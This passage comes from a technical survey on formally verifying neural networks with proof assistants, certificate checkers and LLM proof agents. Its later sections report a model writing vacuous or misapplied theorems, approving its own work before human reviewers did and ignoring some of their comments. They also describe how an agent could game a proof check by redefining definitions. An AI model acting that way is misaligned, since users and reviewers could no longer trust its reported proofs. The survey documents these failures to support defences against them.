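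Another remedy is to keep a linear expression for each neuron instead of two numbers. In the subtraction example, both neurons equal x for x between 0 and 1, so their difference simplifies to 0. An undecided ReLU has no exact linear expression, but straight lines can bound it. For z between −1 and 1, max(z, 0) is at least 0, at least z and at most (z + 1)/2. Proving these bounds takes two cases, but the cases don't multiply across neurons, because the proof for one neuron is finished before the next begins. A tactic such as lra can then combine the inequalities. The bounds still lose some information, so they may be too weak to prove the property.

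Daggitt and colleagues describe recent specialised verifiers that combine these ideas by starting from approximate bounds and splitting the problem into cases when the bounds aren't enough to settle it. Marabou also splits cases, and Elboher and colleagues note that this can make its proofs grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

When an interval tactic fails, changing its settings can help to show why. If higher precision fixes the problem, the cause was rounding. If splitting fixes it, the cause was that interval arithmetic ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. If neither helps, the bound may be false, or it may be true with no margin. The third lemma in the table above has no margin because, with noise of 0.05, y reaches exactly 11, the highest value that still counts as a vertical line. Tactics like approximation work with binary numbers, and 0.05 has no finite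 binary form, so they round it up and get an upper bound slightly above 11 at any precision. simp can prove this lemma because it uses exact fractions.

### How large a network the Isabelle work has reached

Brucker and Stell's published library has two examples, the compass and the line classifier. It doesn't include the digit classifier from their 2023 paper, so a user can't rerun the proofs about that classifier from the library.

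In the PhD thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems* (University of Exeter, 2025), Stell divides the work into three methods. Closed-form verification reduces the network to an exact formula, as with the line classifier. Interval analysis calculates bounds for a whole box at once. Interval refinement divides the box into smaller parts until the bounds are narrow enough.

Stell proves general theorems that support these methods. One is that the interval version of a network is inclusion isotonic, meaning that a smaller input box never produces wider output bounds. Splitting a box therefore can't make the result worse. Another is about Lipschitz continuity. When the interval calculation has a Lipschitz bound too, halving the boxes at least halves the worst-case error, as in the example of x − x. Stell says that refinement converges to arbitrary accuracy, but this describes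 the limit, and getting close to it may take an impractical number of boxes.

Brucker (2025), in *Congratulations to Amy on passing her PhD viva!*, calls the thesis an important step towards using neural networks in safety-critical systems. The methods give a user several ways to prove a bound, but the two public examples have only 46 and 131 weights and biases, too few to show how well the methods scale. The vancomycin network has 9,089, about 70 times as many as the line classifier.

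Plain interval analysis should still be feasible for a network of that size. It takes roughly two multiplications per weight, or about 18,000 in total, which is manageable even with exact fractions. The more likely problem is that the bounds will be too wide to prove anything useful about the dose. Refining them with ten billion boxes would take about 180 trillion multiplications, and the choice between kernel-checked arithmetic and compiled code would then matter a great deal.

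## Using results from specialised neural-network verifiers

Marabou verified the dosing network without checking ten billion boxes. Specialised verifiers choose their splits far better than a simple interval tactic, but a kernel can't accept "the property holds" from an outside program as a proof. A user of Isabelle, Rocq or HOL Light can either assume the answer is right or have the verifier produce a certificate and check it.

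### Assuming the answer

Vehicle assumes the answer. For the car in the crosswind, the Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues print contains two important declarations. In outline, with ψ for the network property, they are:

> Parameter controller : two reals → one real
> Axiom safe : ψ(controller)

The first line introduces a function without defining it, and the second asserts that it has property ψ. The weights appear nowhere. The Isabelle file puts the same information into a locale, which is a named context with its own assumptions:

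> locale WindControllerSpec =
> fixes controller
> assumes safe: ψ(controller)

The difference matters if the verifier is wrong. A Rocq axiom is global, so a theorem in any file that imports the axiom can depend on it without mentioning it in the theorem's statement. A theorem proved inside the Isabelle locale includes the assumption in its statement when viewed from outside the locale: "for every controller, if ψ(controller), then the car stays on the road".

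Suppose Marabou wrongly reports that the network satisfies ψ. If some other function does satisfy ψ, the Rocq axiom is still consistent, but the theorems proved from it are about a function that isn't the network. It is worse if no function satisfies ψ, for example because ψ requires the same output to be above 2 and below 1. Rocq can then prove any statement in the project, including 0 = 1 and statements unrelated to networks. In Isabelle, the same mistake produces a locale that can't be applied to any function, so its theorems are useless, but the rest of the project is unaffected.

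A Rocq user can get the same protection by making ψ a hypothesis of the theorem, as the dosing theorem does. Rocq's Print Assumptions command also lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For a Vehicle project, this list may be longer than expected. For example, the exported dosing file defines the absorption rate k_a as 9/2 and then adds an axiom that k_a is positive, which Rocq could easily have proved. If somebody changed the definition to 0 but kept the axiom, the file would be contradictory.

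In both systems, the kernel has checked that every function with property ψ keeps the car on the road, but not that the trained network has property ψ, for which the user has to trust Marabou and Vehicle. The code that connects Vehicle to training tools and verifiers is about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python. Daggitt and colleagues accept that this enlarges the trusted base, but consider a mismatch between Vehicle and the proof assistant unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. The misplaced brackets in their own Rocq file for the car suggest that the risk is real.

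The user must also make sure that the verified network is still the one in use. Vehicle keeps a cache with a hash of the network file, which changes if the file does. Agda consults this cache whenever it checks its version of the proof. Daggitt and colleagues list cache support for Rocq too, but the Rocq file they print contains a plain axiom and no call to the cache. The Isabelle and Imandra versions have no cache support.

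Daggitt and colleagues chose this design because they consider it impractical to represent realistic networks inside a proof assistant. They count 3,500 operators in PyTorch's format, compared with three in earlier formal models. The drawback is that users cannot reason about the network's internals in the proof assistant.

### How reliable the verifiers are

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives some idea of how reliable verifiers are. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest with 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

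The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, though. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly reports "holds" therefore loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample, and otherwise earns 10 points.

Some developers disclose their tools' limits. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs using samples and an optimiser, and its developer calls the resulting "holds" answers "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A late bug in Agate made it return invalid counterexamples. A Rocq axiom stating a tool's result would show none of this, because it looks the same whichever tool produced the result.

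Errors can also come from misreading the property, because VNN-LIB 1.0 has incompatible variants. VNN-LIB 2.0 came with shared parsers, and every benchmark in the competition's main track included a version in the new format.

The 2026 contest also included SoundnessBench, a soundness benchmark with 60 problems on two networks of about 1.7 million parameters. It uses networks trained to contain counterexamples that the usual attacks don't find. If a verifier reports "holds" for a problem with a known counterexample, the verifier is wrong. This is a much better test than comparing tools with each other, but a verifier could pass all 60 problems and still have a bug that none of them triggers.

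ACT, another entrant, tests its bounds as it runs by passing sample inputs through the network and checking that the results lie within them. Anyone can run the same test on the bounds from any verifier.

Proving a verifier correct would be better still, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature verifier. The code also changes quickly. Two people at Stony Brook University created vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. With a certificate, a separate program checks each answer, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the verifier.

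### Marabou's certificates

When a verifier reports a violation, its counterexample is the certificate. A certificate for "holds" has to rule out every possible counterexample. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, explain Marabou's certificates with this network:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂
z₂ = x₂ − x₁
y = 2·ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁)

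The claim is that y can't lie between 4 and 5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Marabou assumes that 4 ≤ y ≤ 5 and tries to derive a contradiction.

Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs, and let a₁ = f₁ − z₁ and a₂ = f₂ − z₂ be the amounts by which they raise their inputs. The linear part of the problem is then five equations:

(1) 2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
(2) x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0
(3) 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0
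(4) f₁ − z₁ − a₁ = 0
(5) f₂ − z₂ − a₂ = 0

Every variable also has a range. Marabou calculates, for example, that z₂ lies between −1 and 1, f₁ between 0 and 3, and f₂ between 0 and 1. The variables a₁ and a₂ are never negative.

The equations don't yet require f₂ to be the ReLU of z₂, so Marabou splits the problem into two branches. In the inactive branch, z₂ ≤ 0 and f₂ = 0. In the active branch, z₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ = 0, which makes f₂ equal to z₂. Further splits would give a tree of cases. The certificate contains this tree and, for each leaf, a Farkas vector, which is a list with one number for each equation.

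The Farkas vector is named after the Farkas lemma. In the form needed here, the lemma states that a set of linear equations and ranges has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of the equations is impossible within those ranges. The vector contains the weights. In this example, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) works in both branches. It selects equation (3), 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0.

- **Inactive branch:** f₂ = 0, f₁ ≥ 0 and y ≥ 4, so 2f₂ − f₁ − y is at most 0 − 0 − 4 = −4.
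- **Active branch:** f₂ ≤ 1, f₁ ≥ 0 and y ≥ 4, so 2f₂ − f₁ − y is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2.

The expression can't be zero in either branch, so y can't lie between 4 and 5. To check a leaf, a program only has to add up the weighted equations, replace each variable with whichever end of its range makes the sum largest, and test whether the result is negative. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the weights.

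The split wasn't necessary for this claim, since f₂ ≤ 1 held from the start. A harder claim is that y can't lie between 1.5 and 5. Without a split, the equations and ranges allow x₁ = x₂ = 0, f₂ = 0.75 and y = 1.5. But z₂ is 0 there, so f₂ should be ReLU(0) = 0, and this isn't a real counterexample.

After the split, equation (3) still settles the inactive branch, with a maximum of −1.5. In the active branch its maximum is 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so a checker would reject the vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The vector (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) does work. Adding the equations with these weights gives

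x₂ − 4x₁ − a₁ + 2a₂ − y = 0.

In the active branch a₂ = 0, so the left side is at most 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The rejected vector shows that a certificate can fail even though the property is true. Desmartin and colleagues' checker can report which leaf failed, which shows where Marabou's search went wrong.

### A checker proved correct in Imandra

Marabou has its own certificate checker, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues wrote another in Imandra, which calculates exactly, and proved this theorem about it:

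> If the checker accepts a tree for a query, then the query has no solution.

The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, it uses the easy half of the Farkas lemma: if a valid vector exists, there is no solution. At a split, it shows that any solution must lie in one of the two branches. This is true only if the split refers to a ReLU in the query. For two unrelated variables, "f = 0 or a = 0" can leave out most of the possibilities. The checker therefore compares every ReLU split with the query's list of ReLUs.

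Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a network for predicting collisions between vehicles and on controllers for a robot.

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates from Marabou | 293 | 213 |
| Certificates tested (under 5 MB) | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
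| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates, so the experiment shows that a verified checker is practical at this size, but not how often it would catch a mistake.

Desmartin and colleagues report a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times for the whole process, which is the checking time divided by the solving time. Solving and checking together take about 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as solving alone. The Imandra checker is roughly 900 to 8,000 times slower than Marabou's own checker. Desmartin and colleagues think this is mainly because the Imandra checker uses exact arithmetic and stores everything in lists, and they expect better data structures to help.

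Checking a leaf should, in principle, take little computation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the checking time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients in the equations and the length of the fractions. For the dosing network, each leaf needs roughly 9,000 multiplications. The bigger problem is the number of leaves, which can grow exponentially.

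### What the Imandra theorem leaves out

The tests left out 50 of the 506 certificates because they were 5 MB or larger. The omitted certificates probably include the hardest cases, so the average times are likely too low. For some other queries, Marabou found the answer during preprocessing and produced no certificate.

Desmartin and colleagues also switched off one of Marabou's most useful optimisations. Marabou often uses a ReLU to narrow a range during a search. From z₂ ≤ 0.5, for example, it can derive f₂ ≤ 0.5. This step depends on the ReLU as well as the linear equations, so a Farkas vector can't justify it. Desmartin and colleagues call such steps key to verifying larger networks, and the Imandra checker includes code for them, but that code has not been proved correct. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), which makes Marabou's certificates smaller by removing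 irrelevant steps, still lists support for these ReLU steps in its checker as future work.

The method extends fairly easily to other activation functions made of straight pieces. It doesn't cover smooth ones such as the sigmoid, because Marabou approximates them and doesn't produce proofs for the approximations.

A less obvious limit is that the theorem is about the query that Marabou constructs, which includes the ranges of the internal variables. The active branch above used f₂ ≤ 1, which Marabou had calculated from the input ranges. The checker does not verify this bound. Suppose Marabou had wrongly calculated f₂ ≤ 0.2, and the claim was that y can't lie between 0.5 and 5. The claim is false, because the input (0, 1) gives y = 1, but the checker would accept the certificate because 2f₂ − f₁ − y would be at most 0.4 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.1 in either branch.

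An auditor can guard against this by recalculating the ranges with the interval arithmetic from the previous section. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a more systematic solution, with exact certificates for the steps that calculate ranges too. The equations also need checking, because if Marabou misreads a weight in the ONNX file, the certificate will be about the wrong network. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem from the query back to a specification written in a language such as Vehicle's.

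### Checking certificates in Isabelle, Rocq or HOL Light

None of these three systems seems to have an equivalent checker as of late 2026. Desmartin and colleagues say their work could be repeated in Isabelle or Rocq, but they cite no attempt to do so. Daggitt and colleagues, whose August 2026 paper shares two authors with the Imandra work, still describe importing certificates as something for the future.

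Isabelle and Rocq both have proofs of the Farkas lemma, which provide much of the groundwork. The obvious approach is to use the proof by computation described in the previous section, replacing the interval calculation with a certificate checker. The three systems would differ in speed and trust as they do with the interval calculation.

A small tree can be checked with existing tactics, without a new checker. Each leaf is a statement about linear inequalities, which lra in Rocq or REAL_ARITH in HOL Light can prove directly. The user would write out the case splits and call the tactic on each leaf. For the network above, whose tree has two leaves, this would take a few minutes.

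A checked certificate could replace Vehicle's assumption without changing the rest of the proof. In Isabelle, the user would define the actual network, prove ψ for it from the certificate, and apply the locale to it. Every theorem in the locale would then hold for that network with no assumption about Marabou. Defining the network in Isabelle would still involve all the import problems described earlier.

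### Smaller certificates from smaller networks

One way to avoid huge certificates is to verify a smaller network in place of the original. Elboher and colleagues prove separately that the smaller network satisfies the property and that it covers every output the original could produce.

Elboher and colleagues give an example with five hidden neurons. Three of them barely change over the permitted inputs, and together they add between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. Elboher and colleagues replace these three neurons with that interval, added to the output. For each input, the smaller network produces a range of outputs that always contains the original output.

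It is easy to make a mistake when proving coverage, meaning that the smaller network's possible outputs include the original's. One of the encodings that Elboher and colleagues give for entering the smaller network into Marabou mistakenly uses the interval from −0.05 to 0.45, which is their bound on the final output. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original output is 0.2. Three neurons lower that output by at least 0.45, so the two remaining neurons must contribute at least 0.65. With the wrong interval, the smaller network's output would be at least 0.6, which excludes the true value of 0.2. A checker for the coverage proof would catch this mistake, but a certificate for the smaller network alone would not.

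Elboher and colleagues presented this as work in progress and had not yet implemented it or measured how much smaller the certificates become.

### TorchLean

The most ambitious alternative is *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which uses Lean, a prover with dependent types like Rocq. Users write a network in a style close to PyTorch, and Lean turns it into a graph of basic operations. They can run, train and prove theorems about the same graph. In Vehicle, by contrast, the network is an undefined function, and in the Imandra checker it is a list of equations from Marabou.

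TorchLean can check certificates from verifiers in the CROWN family, which use linear bounds on each neuron like those in the previous section. The example network shows how this differs from splitting into cases. Since z₂ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z₂) is at most (z₂ + 1)/2. Since z₁ is never negative, ReLU(z₁) equals z₁. Therefore

y ≤ (z₂ + 1) − z₁ = (x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1.

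This proves, without any splits, that y never exceeds 1, which is its exact maximum. A checker has to confirm the range of z₂ and the linear bound on each ReLU, and then do the arithmetic. For larger networks, such bounds are rarely exact.

Keeping a single definition removes some opportunities for error. George and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate can be valid for a network with the wrong padding or dimension order. TorchLean makes the shape of each array part of its type, which rules out many such mistakes. But a network trained in PyTorch still has to be imported, and the code that runs TorchLean's networks on graphics processors is unverified. George and colleagues mark both steps as boundaries of what Lean has checked.

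A user of Isabelle, Rocq or HOL Light can't simply import a Lean theorem but could copy the design. TorchLean may also have a practical advantage, because two of its authors, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, lead the α,β-CROWN team.

### The difference in scale

| Work | Size of network | Basis for "the property holds" |
|---|---|---|
| Line classifier in Isabelle | 131 parameters | A proof in Isabelle |
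| Imandra checker | 32 and 137 ReLUs | Certificates checked by a verified program |
| Dosing network in Vehicle | 9,089 parameters | Marabou's answer, assumed in Rocq |
| VNN-COMP 2026 | About 100 to 138 million parameters | The verifier's answer |

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has about 15,000 times as many parameters as the dosing network. The competition can include a network that no tool can verify, and the organisers set only 18 problems for VGGNet16, with an average of 20 minutes each. Many of the other networks are much smaller, such as the collision-avoidance networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark. These each have 13,000 parameters and five inputs, which makes them a plausible next target for a verified checker.

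The strongest verifiers do not have the best certificates. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 contest, which had 13 tools and did not include Marabou. Cordeiro and colleagues' 2025 comparison lists Marabou, but not α,β-CROWN, as producing proof certificates.

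## Having language models write the proofs

A certificate checker for Isabelle, Rocq or HOL Light would need many proofs about lists, trees and linear inequalities. Until recently, an expert had to write most such proofs by hand. Large language models can now write many of them, and the kernel checks the result, so a user doesn't have to trust the model. The user still has to read the theorem, especially if the model wrote it too.

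### How a model and a proof assistant work together

Models rarely get a long proof right on the first try, so most systems run them in a loop. The model proposes a proof or part of one, the proof assistant returns the error and the open goals, and the model revises its attempt.

Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCoder*, give an example in Rocq. It comes from a C program that works through an array. In simplified form, the model has to prove the third line from the first two:

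> Every element at a positive index below i lies between −2147483648 and 2147483647.
> The element at index i satisfies is_sint32.
> If 0 < k ≤ i, the element at index k lies between −2147483648 and 2147483647.

Their agent, also called ProofCoder, began by applying the first line directly to k. Rocq returned the goal k < i, which doesn't follow because k may equal i. The model went back and split the proof into the cases k < i and k = i, and the first case worked. In the second case, it tried a tactic that looks for the goal among the hypotheses. This failed because the hypothesis uses the name is_sint32 where the goal has inequalities. The model queried Rocq for the definition, −2147483648 ≤ x < 2147483648, and identified it as equivalent to the goal's inequalities for whole numbers. It unfolded the definition and called `lia`, and Rocq accepted the proof.

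An earlier agent, AutoRocq, found the same two cases and looked up the same definition. But it never unfolded the definition and used up its budget trying to rewrite the array address.

Better feedback from the proof checker helps somewhat. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, point out that Rocq's command-line checker stops at the first error without showing the goal at that point. Their agent, RAIN, temporarily inserts a command that prints the goal, and it skips the failed branch to look for errors in later ones. Without these two features, RAIN succeeded in 86.8% of attempts instead of 90.9%, and its proofs cost about a third more.

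Many systems leave small steps to a hammer. IsabeLLM calls Sledgehammer on the steps that the language model got wrong. In a newer version, Jones and Knottenbelt (2026) add the counterexample generator Nitpick to catch false steps. They also give the language model a history of earlier changes that shows which corrections to keep. They used the tool to prove that, in a model of Bitcoin, all the longest chains agree except near their ends. The complete proof has 395 lines and assumes that honest participants have most of the computing power and that everyone sees the same blocks.

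For Rocq, *Planning to Hammer* (2026) describes a system that splits goals into parts for CoqHammer. Tu, Zhao and colleagues built AutoRocq, which proved 12 of 60 Linux kernel lemmas without CoqHammer and 18 with it (*Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, 2026).

### One tactic at a time, or the whole lemma

AutoRocq builds a proof one tactic at a time. At each step, the model receives a tree of the goals so far and either proposes a tactic or searches Rocq's libraries for useful facts. If the same error keeps coming back, AutoRocq makes the model search before it tries again. Searching helped more than any other feature. On a sample of 70 lemmas, AutoRocq proved 31 with search and about 21 without it.

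Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, took the opposite approach and gave each lemma to Claude Code, a general coding agent that could read the project's files and write a complete proof by any method. Their program, Aria, ran Rocq on each proof and, if it failed, returned the failing line, the error and the open goal. The agent could retry up to 30 times in the same conversation. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, 79% of them at the first attempt. The average lemma took about five minutes and the hardest took 4.7 hours.

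This doesn't show that writing whole proofs works better, because Aria also used a much newer model. Afonso and colleagues ran ProofCoder both ways with the same model. It proved 120 of 200 program lemmas when it could write whole proofs, and 119 when it had to write one tactic at a time. Keeping the parts of a proof that already worked mattered far more. When ProofCoder had to start again after every error, it proved only 81.

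### What the success rates mean

Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026) report the strongest Isabelle results in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, where they compare their agent, AoA, with one from Amazon. The table lists these results with those of the other two systems. Its last column gives the limit for each task or the average cost.

| Agent | Proof assistant | Model | Date | Tasks | Proved | Limit or cost |
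|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq | Rocq | GPT-4.1 | November 2025 | 1,717 mathematical lemmas | 48.0% | $1.22 |
| AutoRocq | Rocq | GPT-4.1 | November 2025 | 641 program lemmas | 30.9% | $1.22 |
| Aria | Rocq | Claude Opus 4.7 | July 2026 | 4,257 Iris lemmas | 100% | 30 retries |
| RAIN | Rocq | GPT-5.4 | October 2026 | 100 theorems from open-source projects | 92.7% of attempts | 30 minutes |
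| ProofCoder | Rocq | GPT-6 Sol | November 2026 | 200 of AutoRocq's program lemmas | 60.0% | 30 minutes |
| AoA | Isabelle | GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Program lemmas (NTP4VC-Pearl) | 89.2% | 3 hours |
| Amazon's agent | Isabelle | GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 50 of the same lemmas | 38.0% | 3 hours |
| None (a single answer) | HOL Light | GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 2,284 lemmas from a cryptographic library | 4.4% to 5.3% | One attempt |

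The task sets differ too much to rank the systems by their scores. Every Iris lemma has a proof, because Kan and colleagues chose lemmas that had proofs and then deleted the proofs. Some of AutoRocq's program lemmas may be false, because many depend on loop invariants, which are statements that should stay true throughout a loop. Tu and colleagues had language models write these invariants, then tested them but did not prove them. Nobody knows how many of ProofCoder's 200 lemmas have a proof, so its score may be closer to the maximum possible than 60% suggests.

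Success depends heavily on the choice of model. On those 200 lemmas, AutoRocq proved 70 with GPT-4.1 and 94 with GPT-6 Sol, although the version that used GPT-6 Sol could also undo its own steps. RAIN succeeded in 92.7% of attempts with GPT-5.4 but only 36.7% with the small model Qwen3.5-Flash. Kan and colleagues found that the open model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas in a file with short proofs, but often failed when a proof needed more than about fifty lines.

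A specialised agent like RAIN may add little when the model is strong. OpenAI's general coding agent Codex scored 94.7%, slightly better than RAIN with GPT-5.4. RAIN's main advantage is price. With the cheap model DeepSeek-v4-flash, it cost about half as much as Claude Code.

In Isabelle, the design of the agent made a bigger difference. On the same 50 lemmas with the same model, AoA proved 46 and Amazon's agent proved 19, though both could call Sledgehammer. Amazon's agent edits proofs as text, so each edit shifts the line numbers below it, and the model has to keep querying the goal at a particular line. AoA stores the proof as a tree and shows the current goal at each node. It also uses a newer proof language, Minilang, in which the model writes the main steps and automatic provers fill in the rest.

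Memorisation could explain some of the high scores, because models have probably seen many public Rocq projects in training. Zhou and colleagues tested for this with Parcas, a project published five weeks after the model's release. RAIN succeeded in 93.3% of attempts on Parcas, compared with 89.8% on older projects with the same model, so memorisation probably isn't the main explanation.

More seriously, most of these tests leave out much of the work in a new project. When an agent reproves a lemma from an existing library, somebody has already found the right definitions and helper lemmas. Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to new research in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, where they wanted to verify an algorithm that decides which types Isabelle should show when it prints a formula. Nobody had stated precisely what the algorithm was supposed to guarantee,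 and the version in Isabelle had a bug.

A team connected Claude Opus 4.6 to a running Isabelle session through Isabelle/Q, a tool that lets a model edit files, search for facts, read goals and call Sledgehammer. The model wrote one formalisation from a human's proof on paper and another from a proof that a model had written, and nobody on the team wrote any Isabelle code. Each formalisation was about 2,000 lines long and cost about $140.

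### Why the HOL Light figure is so low

Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-Codex each of the 2,284 lemmas in their benchmark once. It proved about 100 with medium reasoning effort and 121 with high effort.

The model had far less help than in the other tests. Its prompt contained the goal and one short example proof, but not the file of definitions the goal depends on. It couldn't run HOL Light, search the library or receive error messages. To use a fact such as WORD_NOT_AND, it had to supply the exact name without looking it up. Rao and colleagues allow others who use the benchmark to give a model the relevant machine code, but they didn't include it in their own prompt.

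The lemmas are also difficult. Of the 2,284 lemmas, 859 state that a complete cryptographic routine works correctly, and HOL Light takes hours to check the library's own proofs of the largest ones. So the low figure has at least two causes, and nobody seems to have separated them by giving the same lemmas to an interactive agent. Rao and colleagues call their result an initial baseline, and it is poor evidence of what a current agent could do with access to HOL Light. In the Iris test, Claude Code reached 79% at the first attempt, before seeing any error messages, but it could read the surrounding files.

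Xu and colleagues note that most existing proof agents are for Lean rather than Isabelle, Rocq or HOL Light. They cite Aleph, a Lean system that solves 99.4% of a set of university competition problems at an average cost of $68 each. But methods built for one proof assistant can work in another. Kan and colleagues adapted Aria from Rocq to Lean, where it proved all 72 lemmas they tried.

### What agents can do for proofs about networks

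The tests above cover mathematics, programs and logic rather than neural networks, so their relevance to networks is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for general lemmas, because a lemma about layers is mostly about lists and matrices.

Several gaps described earlier look like suitable tasks for language models. Brucker and Stell's library has no theorem that its graph and layer versions give the same outputs. Aleksandrov and Völlinger still need a proof that their list of regions covers every input. A certificate checker is a larger job, but Isabelle and Rocq already have much of the groundwork.

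Agents could also make system-level proofs cheaper. The Rocq proof for the vancomycin device took about 1,200 lines, which would cost about $84 at the rate of roughly 7 cents a line that Kappelmann and colleagues paid. The real cost would probably be higher, because the dosing proof needs derivatives and exponentials, while their project needed only simple background theory. The estimate also leaves out human review. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes agents that help with another kind of system-level proof in Rocq, which shows that a computer always finishes its tasks before their deadlines. A car's controller needs that guarantee as well as correct outputs.

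Language models read text in small pieces called tokens, and the numbers in a trained network take many of them. A weight such as −11993983/5000000 takes perhaps seven, so a goal containing all 9,089 weights and biases of the dosing network would take over 60,000 tokens to display. ProofCoder has a budget of 200,000 new tokens per lemma, and three displays of the goal would use up nearly all of it.

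A better plan is not to give the agent the network's weights. The agent can write the function `check` from the discussion of interval arithmetic and prove it correct, which takes the same work for a network of any size. The proof assistant can then run `check` on the actual weights. The user should also tell the agent which evaluation methods it may use. Otherwise, in Isabelle, the agent could finish the proof with `eval`, which adds the code generator to the trusted base.

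A better prover also doesn't make the property it proves more suitable. An agent could have proved the overdose theorem for the dosing device without anyone noticing that the theorem also holds for a device that never treats the patient.

### When the model also writes the statement

Kappelmann and colleagues recorded what went wrong when a model wrote the theorems as well as the proofs. They wanted to guarantee that the printing algorithm was complete, meaning that Isabelle can read the printed formula back and recover the original types, and minimal, meaning that the algorithm prints no unnecessary types.

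The minimality claim in the model's first draft on paper was vacuous. A trivial choice satisfied its "there exists", so the claim was true even if the algorithm printed too much.

The first Isabelle version had a different fault. The model proved completeness and minimality inside a locale, under general assumptions, but never applied the locale to the algorithm's output. The kernel correctly accepted every proof, but the proofs established neither property for the algorithm. The model corrected this after a human review. A second review found that the completeness theorem was about the set of types the algorithm selected, not the formula it printed.

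Both faults could easily occur in a proof about a network. Suppose a user asks an agent to prove that a network is robust at x̂, and it proves this:

> There is an ε > 0 such that every x within ε of x̂ receives the same class as x̂.

This resembles local robustness, but it is true of every ReLU network at every input where one class scores strictly higher than the others, because the scores change continuously. The user may have wanted ε = 0.1, but the theorem might hold only for ε = 0.000000001. The second fault would be to prove in a locale that any controller with property ψ keeps the car on the road, without proving that the trained network has property ψ.

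One remedy is to record the theorem statement before the agent starts and reject the proof if the statement has changed. Zhou and colleagues do this, in addition to checking for unfinished proofs and new axioms. Aria has a similar check. Comparing the statement isn't enough if the agent can also edit the definitions. For example, redefining the network as a constant function would make a robustness theorem trivial without changing its wording. ProofCoder prevents this by letting the model edit only the proof.

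Fixing the statement in advance doesn't help a user who wants the model to write the statement. Kappelmann and colleagues had the model review its own paper and then act as outside reviewers. This caught some errors, such as a misused assumption and missing definitions, but the model approved the paper well before the human reviewers did and missed some significant faults that they found. The model also didn't act on every human comment. The formalisation based on its own paper is described as covering any order of processing the types, but it uses one fixed order. This problem remains in the final version, although reviewers raised it repeatedly.

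The formalisation based on the human-written paper needed fewer rounds of review, partly because the paper's definitions were already precise. A user who needs a theorem about a network can likewise save work by writing the final statement by hand, including the imported network's name and the value of ε. That usually takes only a few lines, and the agent can write the rest.

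## From exact arithmetic to the network that runs

Deployed networks typically calculate in 32-bit floating point, which rounds the result of every operation to 24 significant binary digits. A theorem proved about a network over the real numbers can therefore be false for the deployed version.

### One sum in two orders

Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the next number up is 100,000,008. The order of a sum then matters:

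> (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
> (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. In the second, every step is exact.

Suppose the two-neuron network had an extra layer that adds 100,000,000 to each score and then subtracts it. This changes nothing over the real numbers, so the network is still provably robust at ε = 0.1. But in 32-bit arithmetic both scores become 0 for every input in the box, so A no longer has the higher score.

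Graphics processors split long sums into parts, add the parts in parallel and combine the results. *TAO* (2025) lists the order of addition, scheduling and the merging of operations as reasons the same network can give different outputs for the same input. Software can force a fixed order of addition, but this slows the network.

Rounding can also cause trouble with numbers of ordinary size. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that its 32-bit version does:

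> SoftSign(15) = 0.9375
> SoftSign(15.00000286…) = 0.93749994…

Adding 1 to the second input gives a number with one binary digit too many, so the denominator rounds up, and the rounding outweighs the increase in the numerator. So even if a lender has a correct proof that a SoftSign network is monotone in income, the deployed network might still lower a score very slightly when income rises.

### Proofs that miss the deployed network

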